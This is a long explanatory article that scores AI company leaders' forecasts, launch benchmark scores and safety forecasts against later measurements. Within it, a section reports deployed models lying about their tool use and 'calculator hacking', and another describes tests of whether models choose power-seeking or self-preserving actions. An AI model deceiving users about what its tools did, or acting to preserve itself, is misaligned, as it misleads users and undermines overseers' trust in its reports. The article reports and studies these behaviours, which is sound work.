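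At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei used one of the harder criteria. Nolan reports that he said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. Dagens' *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* reports that he claimed there that AI could "replace software engineers within a year", which is closer to the hardest criterion on his list. A few weeks later he told Patel that end-to-end coding would take "one or two years". The Davos forecast ends in January 2027, roughly the earliest date in the forecast he gave Patel, so a grader has to decide which one to score.

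### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI", a much bigger advance than automated coding. It uses the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use a computer in every way a person can, and can work alone on tasks for hours, days or weeks. Amodei likens this to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In March 2025 Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave at least three forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. On the web page introducing its advice to the White House, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the advice itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said "another two years, three years, maybe four" and put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent.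 If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the web page's forecast will have been wrong and Amodei's right, while the submission can't be shown wrong because it said only what could happen. Only Amodei gave a probability, and his four-year limit doesn't expire until March 2029.

Greenblatt turned the website's version into something a grader could use, in another post for Redwood Research in autumn 2025. He inferred that powerful AI would be able to:

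- do all or nearly all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people could;
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", so he took it to mean a probability of around 50 percent. His own estimate was about 6 percent.

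Anthropic will have a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the forecast comes true. Greenblatt's will be 0.004 if it fails and 0.88 if it comes true. On a logarithmic score, Greenblatt would beat Anthropic by about 0.9 bits if the forecast fails and trail by about 3 bits if it comes true. A failure in July 2027 would therefore be only mild evidence against Anthropic's judgment, as Greenblatt himself pointed out. He thought it more important that the company admit the error if there is one.

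He also didn't want to wait until 2027 to find out. Anthropic had published few nearer forecasts, so he constructed a path that would lead to powerful AI by March 2027. He started from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress by a group of outside forecasters, and compressed its remaining timeline to 60 percent of its length. On this path:

- by March 2026, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive;
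- by June, it makes them almost three times as productive and completes most tasks that take an engineer two weeks;
- by September, it makes them about five times as productive and completes most tasks that take many months;
- by December, it does all or nearly all research engineering;
- by February 2027, it does the same for AI research as a whole.

As of December 2026, the forecast is still open, but AI seems to be well behind this path. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. That is hard to reconcile with fully automated research engineering by December. However, the share had risen rapidly from under 1 percent in February, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

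Anthropic's date looks too early, but the date's best-known critic, Greenblatt, based his argument for 6 percent on a trend that was too slow. The trend came from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a software task (in human working time) AI can complete half the time, and it implied about 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview by May, more than half a year ahead of the trend, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

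Amodei restated his forecast in January 2026. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) warned that powerful AI could arrive within one to two years, according to Dagens's summary. That window runs from January 2027 to January 2028 and overlaps with the original one only at the start. If powerful AI appeared in October 2027, Amodei could cite the essay to argue that he was right, while a critic could cite the original forecast on the website to argue that he was wrong.

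### Agents at work, from Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a vaguer forecast on 6 January 2025, writing that the first AI agents "may" start work alongside people that year and "materially change" what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. The first half of the forecast arguably came true. Cherny wrote in January 2026 that Claude Code had written all his code for more than two months, and that it had written 22 pull requests, or proposed code changes, for him in a single day. By his account, then, at least one agent was at work by November 2025.

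The claim about output is harder to judge, because Altman gave no number for "materially" and didn't say how many companies he meant. Anthropic's staff felt 20 to 40 percent faster, which some people would call material, but in February 2026 Patel told Amodei that he couldn't see a boom in new software.

Altman's "may" also makes his forecast nearly impossible to prove wrong. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* opens by reporting that agents "will" join the workforce, but later quotes his actual wording, which includes "may", as does the longer extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025). If a grader reads "may" as a probability of 0.5, Altman's Brier score is 0.25 whatever happened, so the forecast provides no evidence about his judgment.

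OpenAI's next dated target was more specific. In October 2025 Altman announced a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and acknowledged that the company might miss it. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

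Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. One could object that a system that needs help with a day's work can't be trusted with several days' work, though human interns also need help often. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result, and an outsider would need its internal data to check any of this. Among the leaders' forecasts, this is the clearest case of a developer judging its own forecast. OpenAI's verdict may be correct, but it deserves less weight than one from someone else.

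Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar forecast in January 2025, two months before Amodei's. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). He expected it to be very expensive to run at first. Later that month, when Meta released its results, he said such an agent could be "one of the most important innovations in history" (Fortune, 2025).

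A mid-level engineer writes code, but also decides what to write, tests it, and notices when a colleague's plan won't work. By that standard, no AI was a mid-level engineer in 2025. In October, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic would say AI made research engineers perhaps 1.3 times as productive, and he thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Giving everyone an extra engineer should raise productivity by more than that. A lenient grader could answer that Zuckerberg spoke only of an AI "that can write code" and included other companies, and that Cherny's experience fits that description by the end of the year.

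In April 2025 Zuckerberg forecast that AI would write most of the code for certain projects at Meta within 12 to 18 months. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* accused him of moving his deadline from 2025 to 2026. That seems a little unfair, because the earlier forecast was that AI would do an engineer's job, which is different from writing most of a project's code. The headline also extends the forecast to all of Meta's code, but the quotation in jessicata's list covers only the code "going toward these efforts", meaning Meta's own coding agents and related work. The 18 months ended in October 2026, and a grader would need Meta's internal count of AI-written code to score the forecast.

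Zuckerberg acknowledged to Meta staff on 2 July 2026 that AI agent progress over the last four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected*. Paul and Rozen report on a recording of the meeting in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. His remark was about the pace of progress over four months in 2026, so it doesn't settle whether a mid-level AI engineer existed in 2025. But because he said it to his own staff, it suggests that his private expectations were also too optimistic, which makes it more likely that he had believed his public forecasts.

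Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has made the boldest forecasts and moved the date later each year. In 2024 he wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata graded this "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and otherwise "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026. That looks very unlikely in the few weeks left, given that OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities.

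Saying that something will happen "for sure" means giving it a probability of 1. If it doesn't happen, the forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who predicts an event for "next year" every year will eventually be right and may then claim to have seen it coming. But if they gave it a 70 percent chance each year and it happened in the fifth, their average Brier score would be 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50 percent. A less confident forecaster who said 20 percent each year would have a better average, 0.16.

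### Forecasts that were too low

AI leaders' forecasts are sometimes too low. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to $9–10 billion in 2025, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as warning that if you buy computing power for tenfold growth and get only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". By May, according to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026), he was reporting that revenue and usage had grown about 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter, whereas Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth.

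An annualized rate makes this error look larger than it was. Growth of 80 times a year means tripling every quarter, and growth of ten times a year means multiplying by 1.8. So after one quarter Anthropic had about 1.7 times the revenue and usage it had planned for, not eight times. The plan also wasn't quite a forecast. A company that buys too little computing power loses some customers, while buying too much could ruin it, so a sensible company plans for less growth than it expects. But Amodei's guess that growth would slow was a real forecast, and growth sped up in the first quarter instead.

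OpenAI's forecast for AI in science was probably too cautious. jessicata's list includes its forecast that AI would be "capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though the company warned that the others might contain errors. If even a few of the larger results hold up, AI made significant discoveries about two years earlier than OpenAI forecast.

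The same list includes a forecast by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. By METR's measure of 16 hours, they could. But that measure only requires models to succeed half the time, which would be too unreliable for an employee.

### What existing gradings can show

jessicata has done the broadest grading that includes lab leaders. The rules are simple: collect a "convenience sample" of notable predictions, prefer specific ones about the near future, and let one person decide whether each came true, with a sentence of explanation. Of the twelve graded predictions about 2025, one was correct, one partly correct, and ten false or mostly false. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic, who said that no system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks. One of the ten false ones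 was jessicata's own, which had underestimated AI.

Only two of the twelve forecasts come from heads of AI companies, Amodei's about code and Musk's about AI smarter than any human. Both failed, but two forecasts are too few to estimate how often lab leaders are wrong.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded itself by a different rule, the pace of progress. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that quantitative measures advanced at roughly 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. At that pace, something forecast for a year away takes about 18 months. Unlike a count of hits and misses, this rule gives more credit to a forecast that was slightly late than to one that was years off. For Amodei's 90 percent forecast, dividing his median of four and a half months by Greenblatt's range of nine to 15 months gives a pace of between 30 and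 50 percent.

Neither grading gives a hit rate for lab leaders, and the popular lists of their failed predictions are even less suitable. A hit rate is the number of correct forecasts divided by the number that have come due. Suppose one leader gets 15 of 20 forecasts right and another gets five of 20 right. A critic who lists five failed deadlines for each will make them look equally bad, although the first leader is three times as accurate.

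Milder selection can also badly distort a leader's record. If a leader is right 60 percent of the time but people are four times as likely to write down a miss as a hit, only 27 percent of the recorded forecasts will be hits. Gruber says he put Amodei's forecast in his calendar because he expected it to be good for a laugh a year later, and presumably he saved no forecasts that sounded reasonable.

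A usable hit rate requires a complete list of a forecaster's predictions. The State of AI Report publishes all 78 of its forecasts, including those still open, so its hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits, is meaningful. To calculate one for Amodei or Altman, someone would have to record every dated claim in their interviews, essays and podcasts before checking any of those claims. The table below contains mostly famous forecasts, so its rows would not give a usable hit rate. "Open" means that the deadline has not passed.

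| Forecast | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in 3–6 months | Miss | True of some teams by October 2025 | Miss: Redwood Research, jessicata, AI Forecast Ledger. True: Amodei |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code in 12 months | Miss | Nearly right | Lenient: Gruber, in Daring Fireball |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, unlikely | Open | Test by Redwood Research, due July 2027 |
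| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most or all software engineering in 6–12 months | Open, unlikely | Open | No outside grader yet |
| Altman, January 2025: agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Too vague to score | Hit, for programming | No outside grader |
| OpenAI: automated research intern by September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Hit | OpenAI |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI mid-level engineer "probably in 2025" | Miss | Hit, at other companies | No outside grader |
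| Zuckerberg, April 2025: AI writes most code for some Meta projects in 12–18 months | Unknown | Unknown | Only Meta has the figures |
| Musk, 2024: AI "probably" smarter than any single human in 2025 | Miss | Mostly false | jessicata |
| Musk, 2025: superintelligence by the end of 2026 "for sure" | Open, almost certainly a miss | The same | No outside grader yet |
| Amodei, February 2026: Anthropic's growth slows in 2026 | Too low in the first quarter | The same | Amodei's own later figures |
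| OpenAI, 2025: "very small discoveries" in 2026 | Hit | Hit, and too cautious | OpenAI's own results |
| Schrittwieser, 2025: AI works full days alone by mid-2026 | Unclear, as AI may fail half the time | Hit | METR's measurements |

On both the strict and the lenient verdicts, none of the chief executives' forecasts about AI taking over people's work, whether through coding, agents or general intelligence, came true clearly before its date. They were late on the strict verdicts, and some were on time on the lenient ones. If the leaders' errors were random, a few milestones should have arrived early. The lack of early arrivals fits Todd's finding that company leaders were a little too optimistic. As a rough correction, a reader can take the direction of the forecasts seriously and add some months to the dates, though Musk's dates probably need a good deal more.

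The pattern rests on about eight forecasts by four men, and people remember those forecasts partly because they sounded too early. A forecast that came true ahead of time might never have been recorded. OpenAI's forecasts about discoveries and Anthropic's about its own growth were cautious, which is reason enough not to apply the same correction to everything these companies predict.

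## Numerical predictions and launch scores checked by measurement

The chief executives' forecasts were hard to grade mainly because nobody had agreed on what to measure. Developers also predict quantities that someone later measures by a fixed procedure, such as a test score or the share of answers in which a model deceives its user. These predictions rarely come with a probability, so a grader can't calculate a Brier score but can calculate how far off each prediction was.

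### GPT-4 and the scaling laws

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's training of GPT-4. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted this curve to their results:

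L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used in training, and L(C) is the final loss. The constant c is the loss that no amount of computing power can remove, since even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a person will write next. The constant a sets the size of the removable part, and b, which is negative, sets how quickly that part shrinks as computing power grows. If b were −0.1, a value chosen for illustration, a tenfold increase in computing power would cut the removable part by about 21 percent, and a 10,000-fold increase by about 60 percent.

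OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without looking at partial results. The loss was measured on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. OpenAI described the prediction as highly accurate, and GPT-4 lies on the predicted curve in its graph, but the company gave no figure for the error.

OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that solve it, and the fitted law was

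−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

where E_P is the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero if the model solves every problem on every attempt, and it grows as the pass rates fall. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. It described the predictions as very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

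OpenAI had to leave out the hardest problems because small models solved them so rarely that it couldn't estimate the pass rates. So the law predicted how much more reliably GPT-4 would do things that smaller models could already do occasionally. Someone worried about a new and dangerous ability would mostly want to know about the problems OpenAI left out.

The company acknowledged that some abilities were hard to predict and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a man has a 90 percent chance of winning $50 and a 10 percent chance of losing $10, and he loses. The bet was still a good one, worth $44 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in the worked examples the model sees first, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model may learn to judge a bet by its result. Larger models had done worse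 on this task than smaller ones, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) gives another reason that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. They depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers as well as on how much it assigns to the right one. A model that assigns the right answer a 40 percent probability will choose it if three wrong answers have 20 percent each, but not if one of them has 45 percent. A smooth rise in the right answer's probability can therefore produce abrupt changes in the test score.

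In 2024, Google DeepMind published tests for dangerous capabilities along with professional forecasters' predictions of when future models would reach certain scores. DeepMind deserves some credit for tying the predicted dates to existing tests, but the dates count mostly toward the forecasters' track record. Grading them requires newer models' scores on the same tests.

### Launch scores and what outsiders found

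Developers usually announce a model with a list of test scores. An outsider can treat each score as a prediction of what other people will find when they run the same test.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2.0 percent (The Decoder). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company got over 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power while answering (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*). OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Within days Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, tested it and measured a score of about 10 percent (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

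Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests several reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better scaffold, the software that feeds problems to a model and runs its tools. It may also have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The change of problems probably can't explain the gap by itself. A score of 25.2 percent on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the 290 included those 180 and o3 solved only the same 45, it would still have scored 15.5 percent. The public version of o3 also used less computing power than the one OpenAI tested in December.

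OpenAI's claim was a worse prediction of Epoch's result than a forecast of "no change" from 2 percent if error is measured in percentage points, but a better one if error is measured as a ratio. The claim was 15 points too high, while "no change" would have been only eight points too low, but the claim was off by a factor of 2.5 and "no change" by a factor of five. OpenAI had foreseen a large improvement but overstated what the public would get. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that the announcements of o3 and a smaller model, o3-mini, each included two scores, one of 10 percent or less and one of 25 percent or more. The lower score was about right for both models (Epoch's own result for o3-mini was 11 percent), but people remembered the higher one, which Glazer was fairly sure the public had no way to reach.

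OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later acknowledged. Before it announced o3, it had seen many of the problems and solutions, an advantage that most developers lacked. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. The gap between the scores doesn't show that OpenAI broke this promise, because extra computing power and a better scaffold could have produced the same gap.

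GPT-6 Astra's two scores from September 2026 raise a different problem, because the same outside tester produced both. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games that the model has to learn without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the games. The Standard harness was the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI designed.

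| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed a score of 99.9 percent and said that the model "saturates" the test. The number is accurate, but it can mislead when compared with a score from a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage, like many other reports, set Astra's 99.9 percent beside the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness.

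OpenAI had argued for the other set-up five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company found that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI's products use both settings, so it can reasonably say that the Standard harness understates what its customers get. Its case is also stronger because it stated its objection before the Astra scores came out. However, the 62.7 percent score is more useful for comparing companies' models, because they all take the test under the same conditions.

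Before launching the test, ARC Prize's staff wrongly expected AI to need more moves than people, even in games it won. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

### Anthropic's forecasts of rare behaviour

A test score measures what a model can do, but much of the risk depends on what it does when millions of people use it. A developer may try a thousand requests before release and then receive billions, so a failure too rare to appear in the tests can still happen many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from small tests.

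A model's answers vary, so each request has some probability p of producing a harmful answer even if the first answer is harmless. If the model answers n requests once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 10,000 requests that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, this comes to 63 percent. In practice a few requests are usually far more dangerous than the rest, so the researchers predicted how high the highest p would climb as the number of requests grew. They converted each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises, and assumed that the highest scores follow a straight line:

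log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of requests that score at least ψ, a and b are constants, and a is negative. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. In an invented example, the worst request in 100 has a 0.06 percent chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 6.6 percent chance. The line then predicts 37 percent for the worst in 10,000 and 69 percent for the worst in 100,000.

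For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured the probability that the model under test would respond to a request with one particular sentence containing the instructions. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but most of the probabilities were so small that this averaged under two percentage points. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the researchers'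 method.

In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each request and counted any answer that included the key information. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

They also tested whether different instructions from a business customer could make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The method's average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. When the small test had found no instructions that made the model favour the bad action, the method's error was 14 points and the baseline's was 18. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, and the method's lead over the baseline there was rather small.

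In all of these experiments, the "deployment" was more machine-written requests of the same kind, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, have since done similar work with 309 harmful requests, each paraphrased 25 ways. They used 30 percent of the resulting 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst case in the other 70 percent, and report that the predictions were reliable. This extrapolation is much easier because the second set is only 2.3 times as large as the first. If they split the paraphrases at random, versions of the same request would also have been in both sets.

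### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in use

OpenAI has compared its forecasts with real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last answer from each, and had an unreleased model write a new one. A second model counted the bad answers in 20 categories, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. After the release, the researchers made the same count in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases.

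Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. OpenAI registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a revised version on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table gives some of the revised forecasts, in bad answers per 100,000. The "no change" baseline is the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
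|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple is impressive, and nobody could have derived it from the previous model's rate. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this about 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that without those differences the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed one of the differences, so the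 next release should test their explanation.

Over all 20 categories, the median error was a factor of about 1.5, both for the forecasts and for "no change". OpenAI had registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat "no change", and had chosen this score, in which lower is better:

−(1/N)[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

This is the logarithmic score averaged over answers, where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of bad answers among N. The forecasts scored better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis. Much of the shortfall came from calculator hacking. OpenAI's forecasts did better where behaviour had changed a lot. They were closer than "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know before a release which categories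 those will be.

OpenAI also compared its method with its usual safety test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of forbidden content over three releases. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual test seven times. Much of the difference comes from the two earlier releases, which OpenAI analysed in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 alone, each method got seven of nine directions right, but the simulation got all four of the large changes right and the usual test only two.

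The researchers corrected two mistakes after seeing the results, and both corrections made their method look worse. One mistake had put the "no change" rate for fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. They published the scores from before and after the corrections, along with those of the first forecasts from March, which hadn't clearly beaten either baseline. This is a good record for grading forecasts, and it is much more complete than OpenAI's announcement about its research intern. But OpenAI ran the simulation, supplied the conversations and used its own model to count the bad answers. If that model misses some kind of deception, the deception will go uncounted in both the forecast and the outcome, and the two will agree.

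Outsiders can partly check such forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue that governments and independent researchers need methods like this to see how models behave in realistic conditions. To grade their own forecasts, outsiders would still need the developer to publish the real rates.

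### From rates to harm

In each case, the forecasters extrapolated a measured quantity a fairly short way. OpenAI's small models resembled GPT-4 in everything but scale, Jones and colleagues drew their large sets of requests from the same source as their small ones, and GPT-5.4 had much the same users as GPT-5.2. People are good at such forecasts when conditions stay the same, and the good results are evidence that developers understand their own systems.

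These predictions are much weaker evidence that developers can foresee the consequences of a model's behavior. In the category OpenAI calls "mental health", GPT-5.4 gave about five bad answers per 100,000, against a forecast of three. At the measured rate, a billion answers would include about 52,000 bad ones. The company can't determine from this rate how many of the users who received them came to harm, which depends on how vulnerable they were and who else they talked to. The probability that a model writes instructions for a poison also differs from the probability that someone makes and uses it. With GPT-2, OpenAI foresaw the technical progress better than the misuse.

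The worst consequences may also come from failures too rare for these methods to catch. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including it, while a product with a billion conversations would produce it about 100 times.

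## Warnings that a model is or will soon be dangerous

AI developers have also predicted when their models would be able to help someone cause mass harm. Graders have to judge these warnings from tests of what the models can do, rather than wait for an attack. The predicted dates for several of the warnings have now arrived, and outsiders have run a few relevant tests.

### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

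The best-known warning is the one Dario Amodei gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a six-month study of whether AI could supply the hardest steps in using biology to cause harm, which require specialized knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated to the models he expected in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, and saw a "substantial risk" that they could fill in all of the steps "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

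Amodei left out the condition about guardrails in the spoken version of his warning, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported only that he feared this could happen "in as little as two years". Developers did add guardrails, so a lack of attacks can't count against the written warning, which was about what would happen without guardrails.

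One can still test the warning on a "helpful-only" model, a version that its developer hasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer, about a week before Amodei's two-year mark. In the system card, OpenAI reports that it invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the model. The experts thought the model could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. But some of the pieces were still missing after nearly two years, since less experienced users would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars.

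There is less evidence for the third year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, every model the company tested still did worse than the median expert at finding errors in common laboratory protocols. This was a written test, conducted five months before the window closed. Amodei also spoke only of a "substantial risk". Reading that as 30 percent gives him a Brier score of 0.09 if the models fell short, so even a clear failure would be weak evidence against his judgment.

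### When Anthropic would reach its safety levels

Amodei's later forecasts were about Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the precautions a model needs. In 2024 he described ASL-3 as the level at which a model makes terrorists and other non-state groups more capable, for example with biological weapons. At ASL-4, a model would greatly strengthen a state's offensive abilities or come close to surviving and copying itself without human help.

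In April 2024 Amodei told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year", according to a blog's copy of the interview (*KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*). He thought ASL-4 could happen "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". In November he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he "would not be surprised at all" if Anthropic reached ASL-3 in 2025 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

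Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that it did so because of the model's potential to help spread biological and nuclear threats. Amodei had correctly predicted what his company would do and when. But the announcement left open whether the model had the dangerous ability, because Anthropic had not ruled out or established that the model needed the safeguards.

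The standard also seems to have become easier to meet after he made the forecast. On the podcast he had summarized the policy as "you clamp down hard when you can show the model is dangerous", with enough of a buffer that the company wouldn't miss the danger. Six months later Anthropic acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. The buffer may have been meant to allow for this, but a company will usually stop being able to show that a model is below the threshold before it can show that the model is dangerous.

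Amodei told Klein that Anthropic might eventually define ASL-3 more exactly, for instance as a model that accounts for 20 percent of the total risk of biological attacks or increases that risk by 20 percent. Nobody could directly check whether a model met that definition, because there is no good estimate of the risk without AI. He also conceded that many people dismissed the danger and might be right, and that "we don't have any direct hard evidence".

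The ASL-4 forecast is still open. When Amodei gave Klein the dates, Anthropic had not finished defining ASL-4. He explained on the podcast that the company would not specify it until it had reached ASL-3.

### OpenAI's notices and classifications

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company has several times announced that its models were approaching one of them and then, weeks or months later, treated a model as having crossed it.

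| Warning | Later step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
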